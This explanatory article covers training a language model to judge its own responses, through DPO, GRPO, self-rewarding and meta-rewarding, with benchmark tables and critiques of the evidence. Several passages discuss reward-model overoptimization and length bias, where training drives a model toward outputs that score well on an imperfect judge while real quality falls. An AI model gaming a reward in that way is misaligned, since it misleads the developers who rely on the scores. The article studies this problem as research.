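# Training a language model's judging ability alongside its responses

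## How a language model comes to grade its own responses

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Pretraining on a vast body of text gives it broad ability, and developers then train it further to answer requests well. This later training needs a measure of which answers are good, which has usually come from people. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, a separate network that scores any answer. They then freeze the reward model and train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so developers now often have a language model make the comparisons instead.

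That model can be the same one that is being trained. It then works both as the *actor*, which writes responses to prompts, and as the *judge*, which evaluates responses, usually by writing out some reasoning and then a score or a choice. The judge's whole output, including the reasoning, is the *judgment*, and the final score or choice is the *verdict*. A model in both roles can generate its own training data without human labels, but how much it improves depends on how good its verdicts are. Since 2024, researchers have therefore tried to train the judge along with the actor.

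### What a judge does and where it goes wrong

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues described the main ways to use a language model as a judge. In single-answer grading, the judge reads a prompt and one response and assigns a score. In pairwise comparison, it reads two responses and picks the better one or declares a tie. Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of responses, while single-answer grading can miss small differences between similar responses. OpenAI's GPT-4, the strongest judge they tried, agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

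The same experiments found errors that matter more once a judge's verdicts are used in training. GPT-4 misjudged an elementary math problem that it could solve when asked directly, because the answers it was judging misled it. On ten math questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments. With a reference solution in the prompt, it still did so in 3 of 20. When Zheng and colleagues padded numbered lists by restating every item, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in 8.7%.

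Pairwise judges also suffer from *position bias*, a tendency to favor a response because of where it appears. Zheng and colleagues sampled two similar answers to each question from one model and showed them to three judges in both orders. Claude-v1 gave consistent verdicts in 23.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and GPT-4 in 65.0%, and most of the inconsistent verdicts favored whichever answer came first.

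Newer models show less position bias, but they still have it. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including leading models of April 2026, and measured how far each judge's share of first-place picks strayed from one half. The results ran from 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 0.083. This measure can understate the bias, because undue picks of the first place and undue picks of the second cancel out. Counting pair by pair shows more bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges that had to choose picked the same position in both orders in 24% to 53% of pairs. The bias is strongest when two responses are close in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), and two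 responses from the same model often are.

The common remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the responses, and to count a win only when both verdicts agree. This leads to a stricter measure of judges, *position-consistent accuracy*, which is the share of pairs that a judge gets right in both orders. A judge that always picks the first response scores about 50% on ordinary accuracy if the order is random, but zero on position-consistent accuracy.

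### How verdicts become training: DPO and GRPO

Verdicts change nothing until a training method turns them into updates to the model. The simplest raw material is the *preference pair*: two outputs for the same input, one marked as better (chosen) and one as worse (rejected). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on such pairs without fitting a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from a standard assumption about preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability of preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. DPO then takes as an output's reward the amount by which training has raised its log-probability, times a constant. For a prompt x with chosen output c and rejected output r, the loss is

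Loss = −log σ( β · [ (log π(c|x) − log π₀(c|x)) − (log π(r|x) − log π₀(r|x)) ] )

Here π(c|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the chosen output, and π₀ is the same probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before training. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference.

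Before the first update, the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If training then raises the log-probability of the chosen output from −40 to −38 and lowers that of the rejected output from −42 to −45, the bracket becomes 2 − (−3) = 5. With β = 0.1, this scales to 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.622, the loss falls to 0.474. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it would also fall if both outputs became less likely, as long as the rejected output's log-probability fell more.

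If the judge had labeled this pair the wrong way round, the loss at the same point would be 0.974, and reducing it would mean making the worse response more likely. DPO also gives each pair a weight, which is larger the more the model's current ordering conflicts with the label. In this example, the weight is 0.378 for the correct label and 0.622 for the wrong one. A mislabeled pair therefore has more influence when the model already had the order right, and nothing in the formula distinguishes such an error from a useful correction.

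*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the other method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that uses rewards instead of pairs. For each prompt, the model samples a group of outputs (64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments), and a reward model or other grader scores each one. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, applies to every token of the output. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with limits that keep each update small and the model close to a reference model. If four responses earn 5, 4, 4 and 3, the average is 4, the standard deviation is 0.71, and the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If all four earn 4, every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from the scores.

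### Self-rewarding training

In January 2024 Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, put the actor and the judge into one model and let it supply its own preference pairs. They started from Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written responses plus a smaller set of examples of judging. Then they ran a loop:

1. The model writes four responses to each of several thousand new prompts, which a separate, fixed model has generated.
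2. The same model, as judge, scores each response from 0 to 5. It does so three times, and the average counts.
3. The highest-scored response becomes the chosen member of a pair and the lowest-scored the rejected one. If the scores are equal, the pair drops out.
4. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the updated model begins the next round as both actor and judge.

The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. This judge scores responses one at a time, so position bias cannot arise, though ties can.

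The scores come from a *rubric*, a list of five criteria worth one point each. A response earns the first point for being relevant, the second for covering a substantial part of the question, and the third for answering its basic elements usefully. The fourth requires a direct, comprehensive and well-organized answer in the manner of an AI assistant, and the fifth requires an expert answer that fits the question with nothing extraneous. Before any training in judging, the model's agreement with human rankings was 65.1% with this additive rubric, versus 26.6% with another 5-point rubric that described five grades of quality to choose from.

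Yuan and colleagues built their examples of judging, which they call evaluation fine-tuning (EFT) data, from replies that volunteers had ranked. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes the public collection these came from, for which more than 13,500 people wrote prompts and replies, rated them, and ranked alternative replies to the same prompt. The rankings show which replies people preferred, but they contain no reasoning and no scores out of 5. Yuan and colleagues therefore had a version of their model, trained only on the human-written responses, generate judgments of the replies. They kept the judgments whose scores put the replies in the same order as the human ranking, and removed some of those with the most common score, which left 1,630 training examples. The human rankings thus determined only indirectly which judgments counted as good, because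 the filter checked the scores but not the reasoning.

Training on this small set of EFT data raised the model's pairwise agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7% but barely changed the quality of its responses. In a parallel run without EFT data, the judge's scores bunched at 4, which left few usable pairs (541 in the first round and 429 in the second), and the responses improved much less. Part of that shortfall may come from having fewer pairs rather than less accurate ones, though either problem would result from the poorer judging.

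With the EFT data, the model's responses improved each round on AlpacaEval 2, in which a model answers 805 instructions and GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one of its own. The model's win rate rose from 9.94% before the first round of DPO to 15.38% after it and 20.44% after the second. A third round raised it about half as much, to 22.97%, and Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off.

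Some of this improvement may be due to longer responses. The average response grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters over the two main rounds, and AlpacaEval's judge tends to favor longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% by asking it to be verbose instead of concise. They proposed a length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to estimate which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been equally long. Under this measure, the same change in instructions raised the win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Yuan and colleagues reported the uncontrolled rate, but they also compared responses to 50 instructions by hand, without knowing which model had written each one, and the later models again did better.

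### The missing signal for the judge

After the seed data, the loop trained the model only on pairs of responses, never on a good judgment paired with a bad one, so none of this training targeted judging. The model's agreement with human rankings still rose from 78.7% to 80.4% after the first round of DPO and to 81.7% after the second. Yuan and colleagues suggest that judging improved because it is a form of instruction following, which the model was getting better at. That is plausible, but the test used human-written Open Assistant replies, whereas in the loop the model ranked its own responses, which kept getting longer.

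A judge that falls behind the actor can mislead it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) first studied this danger. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the study used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and trained a language model against an imperfect proxy. As the language model moved away from its starting point, the gold reward first rose and then fell. Later work found the same pattern with direct methods such as DPO, which use no separate reward model.

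A model's scores for its own answers can be unreliable from the start. In *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), a small model scored its own answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and its scores correlated slightly negatively (−0.2) with those of a stronger judge. Training with DPO, which used only the best and worst answers, still improved the model by 1.5 points with its own scores, compared with 7.7 points with the stronger judge's. Training on the full ranking of answers left the model performing well below where it had started.

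To be useful for training, a judge must give clearly different rewards to a model's outputs as well as be accurate. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can produce arbitrarily slow learning if it gives a model's outputs nearly equal rewards. It also shows that the same reward model can give clearly different rewards to one language model's outputs and nearly equal rewards to another's. A judge that suits the actor in the first round of training may therefore produce little learning by the fourth. *DeepSeekMath* notes a similar problem with ordinary reward models and tries retraining them on the current model's outputs during training.

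*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for the fading gains. The paper reran self-rewarding training on Llama 3.1 8B and used an outside judge, GPT-4o-mini, to score the pairs. The gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank ninefold over the rounds. The paper argues that when the two responses are similar, DPO's push toward one nearly cancels its push away from the other. Its remedy took rejected responses from the initial model whenever those scored lower, and chosen responses from a briefly trained successor whenever those scored higher, without giving the judge any new training signal. With about the same computation, this reached 29.44% on AlpacaEval 2, against 19.69% for ordinary self-rewarding. Anyone who attributes later gains to a better judge therefore has to show that better-separated pairs would not have done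 as well.

That calls for a separate test of judges. The usual one is *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which has nearly 3,000 prompts in chat, safety and reasoning, each with a chosen and a rejected response. A judge's score is the percentage of pairs it orders correctly, and random guessing would score 50%. Strong models have little room left to improve on it, as the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested scored between 82.9% and 95.6%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder. Most of its prompts require the judge to pick the one right response among four, and models score about 20 points lower on it. Malik and colleagues also found that the reward model with the highest score is not always the best one to train with. If it comes from a different model family than the actor, the trained responses can be markedly worse. A gain on RewardBench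 therefore does not guarantee a gain on AlpacaEval 2.

### Where can the label for a good judgment come from?

DPO and GRPO can train a judge just as they train an actor, by treating judgments as the outputs. DPO needs a label showing which of two outputs is better, and GRPO needs a reward for each output. The judge provides these labels or rewards for responses, and researchers have tried four sources of them for judgments.

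The easiest feedback to get on a model's judgments is the model's own opinion. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) has the model act as a *meta-judge*, comparing two of its own judgments. This works for any prompt, but a model that misjudges a response may also misjudge its own assessment of that response.

Judgments can also be checked against a *pair ordered by construction*, in which the better response is known from how the two were produced. In RewardBench 2, for example, a language model slightly alters a prompt, and a response to the altered prompt serves as an off-topic response to the original. A judgment is good if it ranks the response to the original prompt higher. No one has to label the better response, but a judge trained this way may learn to spot planted faults better than natural ones.

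Problems in mathematics and some other fields have a *checkable answer*, which a program can compare with a reference solution. Training then rewards the model when its judgment favors the response with the correct final answer. Whether the answer is correct is hard to dispute, but a request to draft a letter has no checkable answer, and a response can reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

Finally, human experts can grade the judgments themselves. Constructed pairs and checkable answers can only be used to check whether the verdict is correct, so a judgment with bad reasoning and a correct verdict gets full credit. An expert can also mark down the reasoning, but this requires the human labor that self-rewarding training was meant to avoid.

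## Meta-rewarding (July 2024) and how it trains one model in three roles

The model's own opinion is the only source of labels for judgments that needs no reference answers, planted faults or experts. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, which Wu, Yuan and colleagues released in July 2024, bases its training loop on that opinion. Four of the eight authors had also worked on self-rewarding training, and they suspected its gains faded because it trained the model only as an actor. They therefore gave the same model a third role, meta-judge, and trained the judge on the meta-judge's comparisons.

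### One round of the loop

Each round starts with one model and 5,000 prompts:

1. As actor, the model writes seven responses to each prompt.
2. As judge, it writes 11 judgments of each response, using the additive 5-point rubric from self-rewarding. The average of the 11 scores becomes the response's score.
3. For each prompt, one response becomes the chosen member of a preference pair and another the rejected member, depending on their scores and lengths.
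4. For one of the seven responses, the model as meta-judge compares the 11 judgments two at a time. The best and worst judgments form a second preference pair.
5. DPO trains the model on both kinds of pairs together, and the updated model begins the next round in all three roles.

The model judges each response 11 times for two reasons. First, the rubric allows only whole points, so single scores often tie, and averaging 11 of them can break the tie. Second, step 4 requires a better and a worse judgment, and repeated judgments differ because the model samples its text with some randomness. Wu and colleagues settled on 11 after early experiments in which more judgments did not bring the scores closer to human ratings.

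The meta-judge adds a lot of computation. Seven responses to each of 5,000 prompts make 35,000 in total, and judging each response 11 times produces 385,000 judgments. The meta-judge compares judgments of only one response per prompt, but those 11 judgments form 55 pairs, and comparing every pair in both orders takes 110 comparisons. Over 5,000 prompts, that is up to 550,000 comparisons, more than the number of judgments.

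### Choosing response pairs without rewarding length

Self-rewarding training pairs the highest-scored response with the lowest-scored one. Because the judge tends to favor long responses, the model's responses grow from round to round. Wu and colleagues therefore added a parameter, ρ (rho), which sets how much of the score they give up for a better balance of lengths. If S_max and S_min are the highest and lowest average scores for a prompt, the rule is:

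Chosen = the shortest response scoring at least (1 − ρ) · S_max + ρ · S_min

Rejected = the longest response scoring at most (1 − ρ) · S_min + ρ · S_max

With ρ = 0, only the top and bottom scores qualify, and the rule is the same as in self-rewarding. Suppose instead that ρ is 0.4 and that the seven responses to a prompt look like this:

| Response | Average score | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
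| 1 | 4.8 | 2,600 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1,900 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 1,500 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 2,300 |
| 6 | 3.4 | 1,700 |
| 7 | 3.0 | 1,400 |

The upper threshold is 0.6 × 4.8 + 0.4 × 3.0 = 4.08. Responses 1, 2 and 3 reach it, and response 3 is the shortest, so it becomes the chosen response. The lower threshold is 0.6 × 3.0 + 0.4 × 4.8 = 3.72. Responses 5, 6 and 7 fall below it, and response 5 is the longest, so it becomes the rejected response. Response 4 is the shortest overall, but its score lies between the thresholds, so it is neither chosen nor rejected.

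With ρ = 0, the pair would have been responses 1 and 7, and DPO would have trained the model to prefer an answer 1,200 characters longer than the rejected one. With ρ = 0.4, the chosen response is 800 characters shorter than the rejected one, but their scores differ by only 0.4 points instead of 1.8. In general, the rule guarantees a gap of only (1 − 2ρ) times the full range, here 0.36 points, and at ρ = 0.5 it guarantees none. A small gap makes the label more likely to be wrong. It may also weaken training, as Wang and colleagues described for self-rewarding, where chosen and rejected responses became too similar.

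### Turning comparisons of judgments into a DPO pair

To train the judge, the loop picks the response to each prompt that the judge is least certain about, which is the one whose 11 scores have the highest variance. Suppose one response receives nine 4s and two 5s, for a variance of 0.15, and another receives four 2s, three 4s and four 5s, for a variance of 1.69. The loop sends the second response to the meta-judge. Since a response cannot deserve both a 2 and a 5, at least some of its judgments must be wrong.

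The meta-judge's prompt contains the user's question, the response, the rubric and two of the judgments. The model's task is to decide which judgment is more accurate under the rubric, considering how well each follows the rubric, how accurately it evaluates the response and how consistently it applies the criteria. The model explains its reasoning and then names a winner.

Position bias affects these comparisons as it does any pairwise judging. The loop therefore runs each comparison in both orders, and it also gives less weight to wins in whichever position wins more often. If W₁ is the number of wins by the judgment in first place and W₂ the number of wins by the judgment in second place, the weights are:

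ω₁ = W₂ / (W₁ + W₂) for a win in first place

ω₂ = W₁ / (W₁ + W₂) for a win in second place

The weighted wins go into a table, the battle matrix B. Its entry for judgments m and n records how strongly m beat n:

B(m, n) = ω₁ (if m won in first place) + ω₂ (if m won in second place)

A tie or an unreadable verdict adds nothing. From this table, the loop computes a score ε for each judgment, called an Elo score after the rating system in chess. It looks for the scores that make the recorded wins most probable, which means maximizing

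Σ B(m, n) · log σ(ε_m − ε_n)

over all ordered pairs of judgments. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, the same assumption about preferences on which DPO rests.

Take three judgments of one response, A, B and C, and suppose that the six comparisons come out as follows:

| First place | Second place | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | A |
| B | A | A |
| B | C | B |
| C | B | B |
| A | C | A |
| C | A | C |

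A beats B in both orders, and B beats C in both orders. Between A and C, whichever comes first wins. First place has four wins and second place two, so ω₁ = 2/6 = 1/3 and ω₂ = 4/6 = 2/3. The battle matrix is then:

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's wins | – | 1 | 1/3 |
| B's wins | 0 | – | 1 |
| C's wins | 1/3 | 0 | – |

A's two wins over B add up to 1/3 + 2/3 = 1. The contradictory results between A and C give each of them 1/3, so they favor neither. The zero-centered scores that maximize the sum are about 1.05 for A, 0 for B and −1.05 for C. With these scores, the model gives A an 89% chance of beating C, even though their direct comparisons were split, because A beat B and B beat C.

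The position weights only reduce the influence of contradictory verdicts that follow the common position bias. They never decide which judgment is ahead in a pair with two readable verdicts, because a judgment that wins in both orders gets 1 whatever the weights, and contradictory verdicts give both sides the same amount. If both weights were one half, the scores in this example would be 0.76, 0 and −0.76, in the same order but closer together. With 11 judgments, equal weights can also change which one comes first or last.

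The judgment with the highest Elo score, here A, becomes the chosen output, and the one with the lowest score, here C, becomes the rejected output. The input for DPO is the judge's original prompt, which contains the question, the response and the rubric. The two outputs are the full texts of A and C, including their reasoning. Training makes the whole of A more likely relative to the whole of C and does not use B.

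The meta-judge also tends to prefer longer judgments, which would make the judge wordier with each round, so Wu and colleagues dropped pairs whose chosen judgment was over a length limit. The limit was 1,100 in the first round and 1,000 in the second, apparently in characters.

Nothing in this procedure checks a judgment against anything outside the model. If judgments A, B and C all overlook the same factual error in the response, one of them still wins. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, a survey by Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), concludes that stacking models to judge one another has limited value, because the models share similar biases and the process mostly tests internal consistency rather than truth. Still, a judge that gives the same response a 2 and a 5 is at fault, and a method that removes this inconsistency could improve the average score. The survey also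 describes a related method, Self-Rationalization, which can build pairs of judgments from a meta-judge's ranking, from a majority vote among the scores or from known correct scores. In that method, pairs with a wider margin between the two judgments gave better results, which supports taking only the extremes.

### Four rounds on an 8-billion-parameter model

The seed model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. It could already follow instructions, so Wu and colleagues skipped the training on human-written responses that self-rewarding had begun with. They kept the training on EFT data, the judgments filtered by human rankings, so the method still used human preferences at the start, but not afterward. Llama 2 70B had written a pool of 20,000 prompts, and each of the four rounds used 5,000 of them.

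Only the first two rounds used pairs of judgments. In the third and fourth, DPO trained the model only on pairs of responses, because growing position bias in the meta-judge hindered further gains. The judge still changed in those rounds because it shares all its weights with the actor, but no training targeted it.

As a control, Wu and colleagues ran self-rewarding training from the same model, after the same EFT step, with the same length rule available and no pairs of judgments. Each DPO run lasted ten epochs (passes through the data), from which they picked one checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, to carry forward. The settings differed between the two methods:

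| Round | Meta-rewarding: pairs used | Meta-rewarding: ρ | Meta-rewarding: epoch picked | Control: ρ | Control: epoch picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | responses and judgments | 0 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | responses and judgments | 0.32 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | responses | 0.32 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | responses | 0.4 | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |

In the first round, both methods replaced the ρ rule with a simpler one, which discarded any pair whose chosen response exceeded 2,500 characters.

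### Effect on the responses

Wu and colleagues evaluated the responses mainly by their length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and their score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests selected from a public chatbot comparison site. On both benchmarks, a GPT-4 model judges each answer against one from a fixed GPT-4 baseline. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Stage | AlpacaEval 2, control | AlpacaEval 2, meta-rewarding | Arena-Hard, control | Arena-Hard, meta-rewarding |
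|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 22.9% | 22.9% | 20.6% (18.6–22.4) | 20.6% (18.6–22.4) |
| After EFT | 25.5% | 25.5% | 24.2% (22.2–26.0) | 24.2% (22.2–26.0) |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 23.2% (21.5–25.1) | 25.1% (23.2–26.9) |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 26.3% (24.2–28.6) | 27.4% (25.4–29.4) |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 28.2% (26.2–30.1) | 27.6% (25.3–30.2) |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 27.3% (25.3–29.5) | 29.1% (26.8–31.2) |

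The headline result is a rise from 22.9% to 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2, but most of that gain did not depend on training the judge. Starting from the model after EFT, the control gained 10.0 points and meta-rewarding gained 14.0. The 22.9% starting point is also a little low. Wu and colleagues got 24.6% when they evaluated the seed model themselves, probably because they formatted the prompts differently.

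On AlpacaEval 2, meta-rewarding's length-controlled win rate was higher than the control's in all four rounds, by 0.9, 2.3, 0.6 and 4.0 points. Almost all of the final lead came from the fourth round, in which neither method trained on judgments. Better judging from the first two rounds may have helped late, when the control had nearly stopped improving. But the two methods had also used different values of ρ since the second round, which could have contributed. Without length control, the lead grew earlier, with gaps of 0.5, 3.5, 2.7 and 4.1 points, though meta-rewarding's responses were also longer in the second and third rounds.

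The Arena-Hard results give weaker support. Meta-rewarding clearly improved on the seed model, but 3.6 of the 8.5 points it gained came from the EFT step. It led the control by 1.8 points in the last round, but the confidence intervals mostly overlap. The control was ahead in the third round, and the difference between the two methods' best rounds is 0.9 points.

Meta-rewarding also has a modest advantage on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10. The seed model scored 8.12 overall, while the control finished at 8.03 and meta-rewarding at 8.29. Both methods trained only on single questions, and both got slightly worse in the second turn, where the score fell from the seed model's 7.91 to 7.68 for the control and 7.84 for meta-rewarding.

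Wu and colleagues sorted the AlpacaEval 2 questions into 18 categories, and the final model beat the seed in 17, although it gained little in mathematics or travel. They also compared meta-rewarding with self-play preference optimization (SPPO), which trains the same seed model in rounds but uses an outside reward model trained on a large set of human and GPT-4 data. SPPO reached 38.8%, slightly less than meta-rewarding, which had only the small EFT set as outside data on judging.

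### What the comparison with self-rewarding isolates

The control shares meta-rewarding's seed model, EFT step, prompts and training method, so none of these can explain meta-rewarding's lead. Length probably doesn't explain it either, since the final responses averaged 2,003 characters with meta-rewarding and 2,005 with the control, and the lead was about 4 points with or without adjusting for length.

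The different values of ρ are harder to dismiss. Wu and colleagues tried other values for the control in the fourth round:

| Control, round 4 | Length-controlled win rate | Uncontrolled win rate | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 34.7% | 36.1% | 2,063 |
| ρ = 0.1 (reported result) | 35.5% | 35.4% | 2,005 |
| ρ = 0.3 | 35.8% | 32.0% | 1,806 |

Even the best of these is 3.6 points behind meta-rewarding, so the choice of ρ in the last round does not explain the gap by itself. The choice in earlier rounds might also explain part of it. Meta-rewarding used ρ = 0.32 in the second and third rounds while the control used 0, and no experiment ran the control with 0.32 in those rounds. For meta-rewarding, Wu and colleagues tried four values in the fourth round but reported win rates only for 0.4. For the other three they gave only the length of the responses, which ran from 2,067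 to 2,212 characters, so we don't know how much meta-rewarding's 39.4% win rate depends on ρ.

The choice of checkpoints raises a similar problem. In the second round, meta-rewarding continued from the fourth-epoch checkpoint and the control from the first-epoch checkpoint, and Wu and colleagues gave no criterion for choosing them. If they used AlpacaEval 2 results to choose, both methods' results are somewhat inflated, more so for the method that received more tuning. Sampling error adds further uncertainty, since with 805 questions the standard error of an uncontrolled win rate near 39% can be as large as 1.7 points. The tables also report only one trained model for each method and round. A 4-point lead is still good evidence, but repeating the training with new random seeds could shrink it considerably.

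Even a perfectly matched comparison would not show why the actor improved. Wu and colleagues argue that training on judgments makes the judge more accurate, that a more accurate judge picks better response pairs, and that better pairs improve the actor. But the judge and the actor share their weights, so training on judgments also changes the actor directly. Practice in explaining scores might help the model write better responses, even if the choice of pairs never improved. The judgment pairs also add training examples, and the control had no extra examples in their place. One way to separate these effects would be to have the trained judge pick response pairs for an actor that had never trained on judgments.

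Experiments with outside judges come close to this, because they change the choice of pairs without training the actor to judge. Wu and colleagues replaced the model's own scores with those of Starling-RM-34B, a reward model with about four times as many parameters as the actor. After one round, the actor reached 24.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.9% for meta-rewarding, perhaps because the reward model gave long answers higher scores. Wang and colleagues ran self-rewarding training on Llama 3.1 8B with Auto-J, a separate judge model. The 6-billion-parameter version of Auto-J did about as well as the actor's own judging, and the 13-billion-parameter version did clearly better. A better judge can thus improve the responses, but a larger or more specialized judge does not always work better.

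The peer-reviewed version of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, published in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing, reports the same results on the same model and adds no experiments, so these questions remain open. In 2024, Wu and colleagues wrote that they "hypothesize" that neglect of the judge was a major limitation of self-rewarding. In the 2025 version, they state this as fact and leave out their earlier admission that the judge had improved little on responses the model had not written.

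### The same comparison on a newer model

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* called its 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2 remarkable for a model with 8 billion parameters, which was fair in 2024 because it beat an early version of GPT-4. According to *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which is half the size, scores 59.4% before any further training. Reinforcement learning against an external reward model raised its score to 80.9%. Later checkpoints from that run earned higher rewards but did worse on AlpacaEval 2, so a fixed reward model can still mislead a much stronger actor.

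Whether training the judge still helps such models is a separate question, and there is one direct test. Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SERL*, ran self-rewarding and meta-rewarding on Qwen3-8B as baselines for a method of their own. They left out the EFT step because it brings in outside labels. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| Stage | Self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding |
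|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Round 1 | 51.3% | 54.7% |
| Round 2 | 50.0% | 53.8% |
| Round 3 | 51.2% | 53.8% |
| Round 4 | – | 52.5% |

Meta-rewarding scored 2.6 to 3.8 points higher than self-rewarding in each of the three rounds that both methods completed, a lead similar to the one on Llama. It gained 2.4 points in the first round but had lost nearly all of them by the fourth. Self-rewarding never rose above the starting score.

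This test was less favorable to both methods than the original. Ou and colleagues split 5,000 prompts across all the rounds, whereas Wu and colleagues used 5,000 in each. They also kept the original papers' hyperparameters, which had suited Llama models. Without the EFT step, the first judgments came from a model with no specific training in judging. Meta-rewarding depends on those judgments both to rank the responses and as material for the meta-judge. Any of these conditions, rather than the method itself, may explain why the gains faded.

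The lead disappeared on other tasks. Ou and colleagues also trained models to summarize news articles and to continue stories, and had GPT-4o compare the results with those of their own method, SERL. After three rounds, SERL's win rate in summarization was 59.5% against self-rewarding and 64.8% against meta-rewarding. In story writing, the rates were 55.2% and 56.7%. Meta-rewarding did worse against SERL than self-rewarding did on both tasks, though the difference in story writing is too small to mean much with 300 test prompts.

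## What meta-rewarding did to the judge

The argument for meta-rewarding depends on the judge improving, since a better judge should pick better response pairs. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that the judge did improve, based on one comparison with human rankings and two with GPT-4's verdicts. The three comparisons give different results, and none shows a clear and lasting gain.

### Agreement with human rankings

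The human comparison used 190 held-out prompts from Open Assistant, with 580 replies that volunteers had written and ranked. The judge scored each reply 11 times, and its replies were ranked by average score. Agreement is the share of reply pairs that the judge and the volunteers put in the same order. The Spearman correlation compares whole rankings, with 1 for identical order and 0 for no relation. The control is again self-rewarding training.

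| Stage | Agreement, control | Agreement, meta-rewarding | Spearman, control | Spearman, meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 62.8% | 62.8% | 0.315 | 0.315 |
| After EFT | 63.2% | 63.2% | 0.321 | 0.321 |
| Round 1 | 63.0% | 57.7% | 0.298 | 0.210 |
| Round 2 | 64.1% | 66.6% | 0.347 | 0.382 |
| Round 3 | 60.2% | 63.4% | 0.251 | 0.329 |
| Round 4 | 61.5% | 63.0% | 0.283 | 0.326 |

The judge's agreement fell after the first round of judge training, peaked at 3.8 points above the seed model after the second, and was back within 0.2 points of the seed model by the fourth. The 580 replies form at least 600 pairs, which would give a standard error of about 2 points if the pairs were independent. Pairs from the same prompt share replies, so the true error is larger, and the second-round peak could be partly luck.

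Ties explain much of the swing in agreement. When Wu and colleagues left out tied pairs, agreement was 64.6% after EFT, 62.0% after round 1 and 68.3% after round 2. If a tie counts as half an agreement in the main figures, as it does in the GPT-4 tests, the judge must have given equal scores to about 10% of pairs after EFT, 35% after round 1 and 9% after round 2. More than half of the first-round drop therefore came from the increase in ties, and the rest came from the judge ranking more of the remaining pairs wrongly.

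These rates are probably not comparable with the higher ones, 78.7% to 81.7%, that Yuan and colleagues reported for their 70-billion-parameter judge on Open Assistant rankings, most likely because the two papers treated ties differently. When the larger judge's agreement was 78.7%, its Spearman correlation was only 0.279, while the Llama 3 seed model had a higher correlation, 0.315, with agreement of only 62.8%.

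### Agreement with GPT-4

Because the judge scores model-written responses during training, Wu and colleagues also tested it on responses from the seed model. They had no human labels for these, so they used GPT-4's judgments as the standard.

For the first test, the seed model wrote two responses to each prompt, and GPT-4 compared them in both orders. Wu and colleagues kept the 170 pairs on which GPT-4's two verdicts matched and tested every judge on them. For the second test, the seed model wrote seven responses to each prompt, each judge picked the best and the worst, and GPT-4 compared those two. The results below for the second test exclude ties.

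| Stage | Fixed pairs, control | Fixed pairs, meta-rewarding | Self-chosen pairs, control | Self-chosen pairs, meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 56.0% | 56.0% | 61.0% | 61.0% |
| After EFT | 51.5% | 51.5% | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| Round 1 | 56.5% | 56.5% | 59.6% | 68.8% |
| Round 2 | 52.7% | 55.1% | 60.0% | 72.3% |
| Round 3 | 55.7% | 58.6% | 72.7% | 76.8% |
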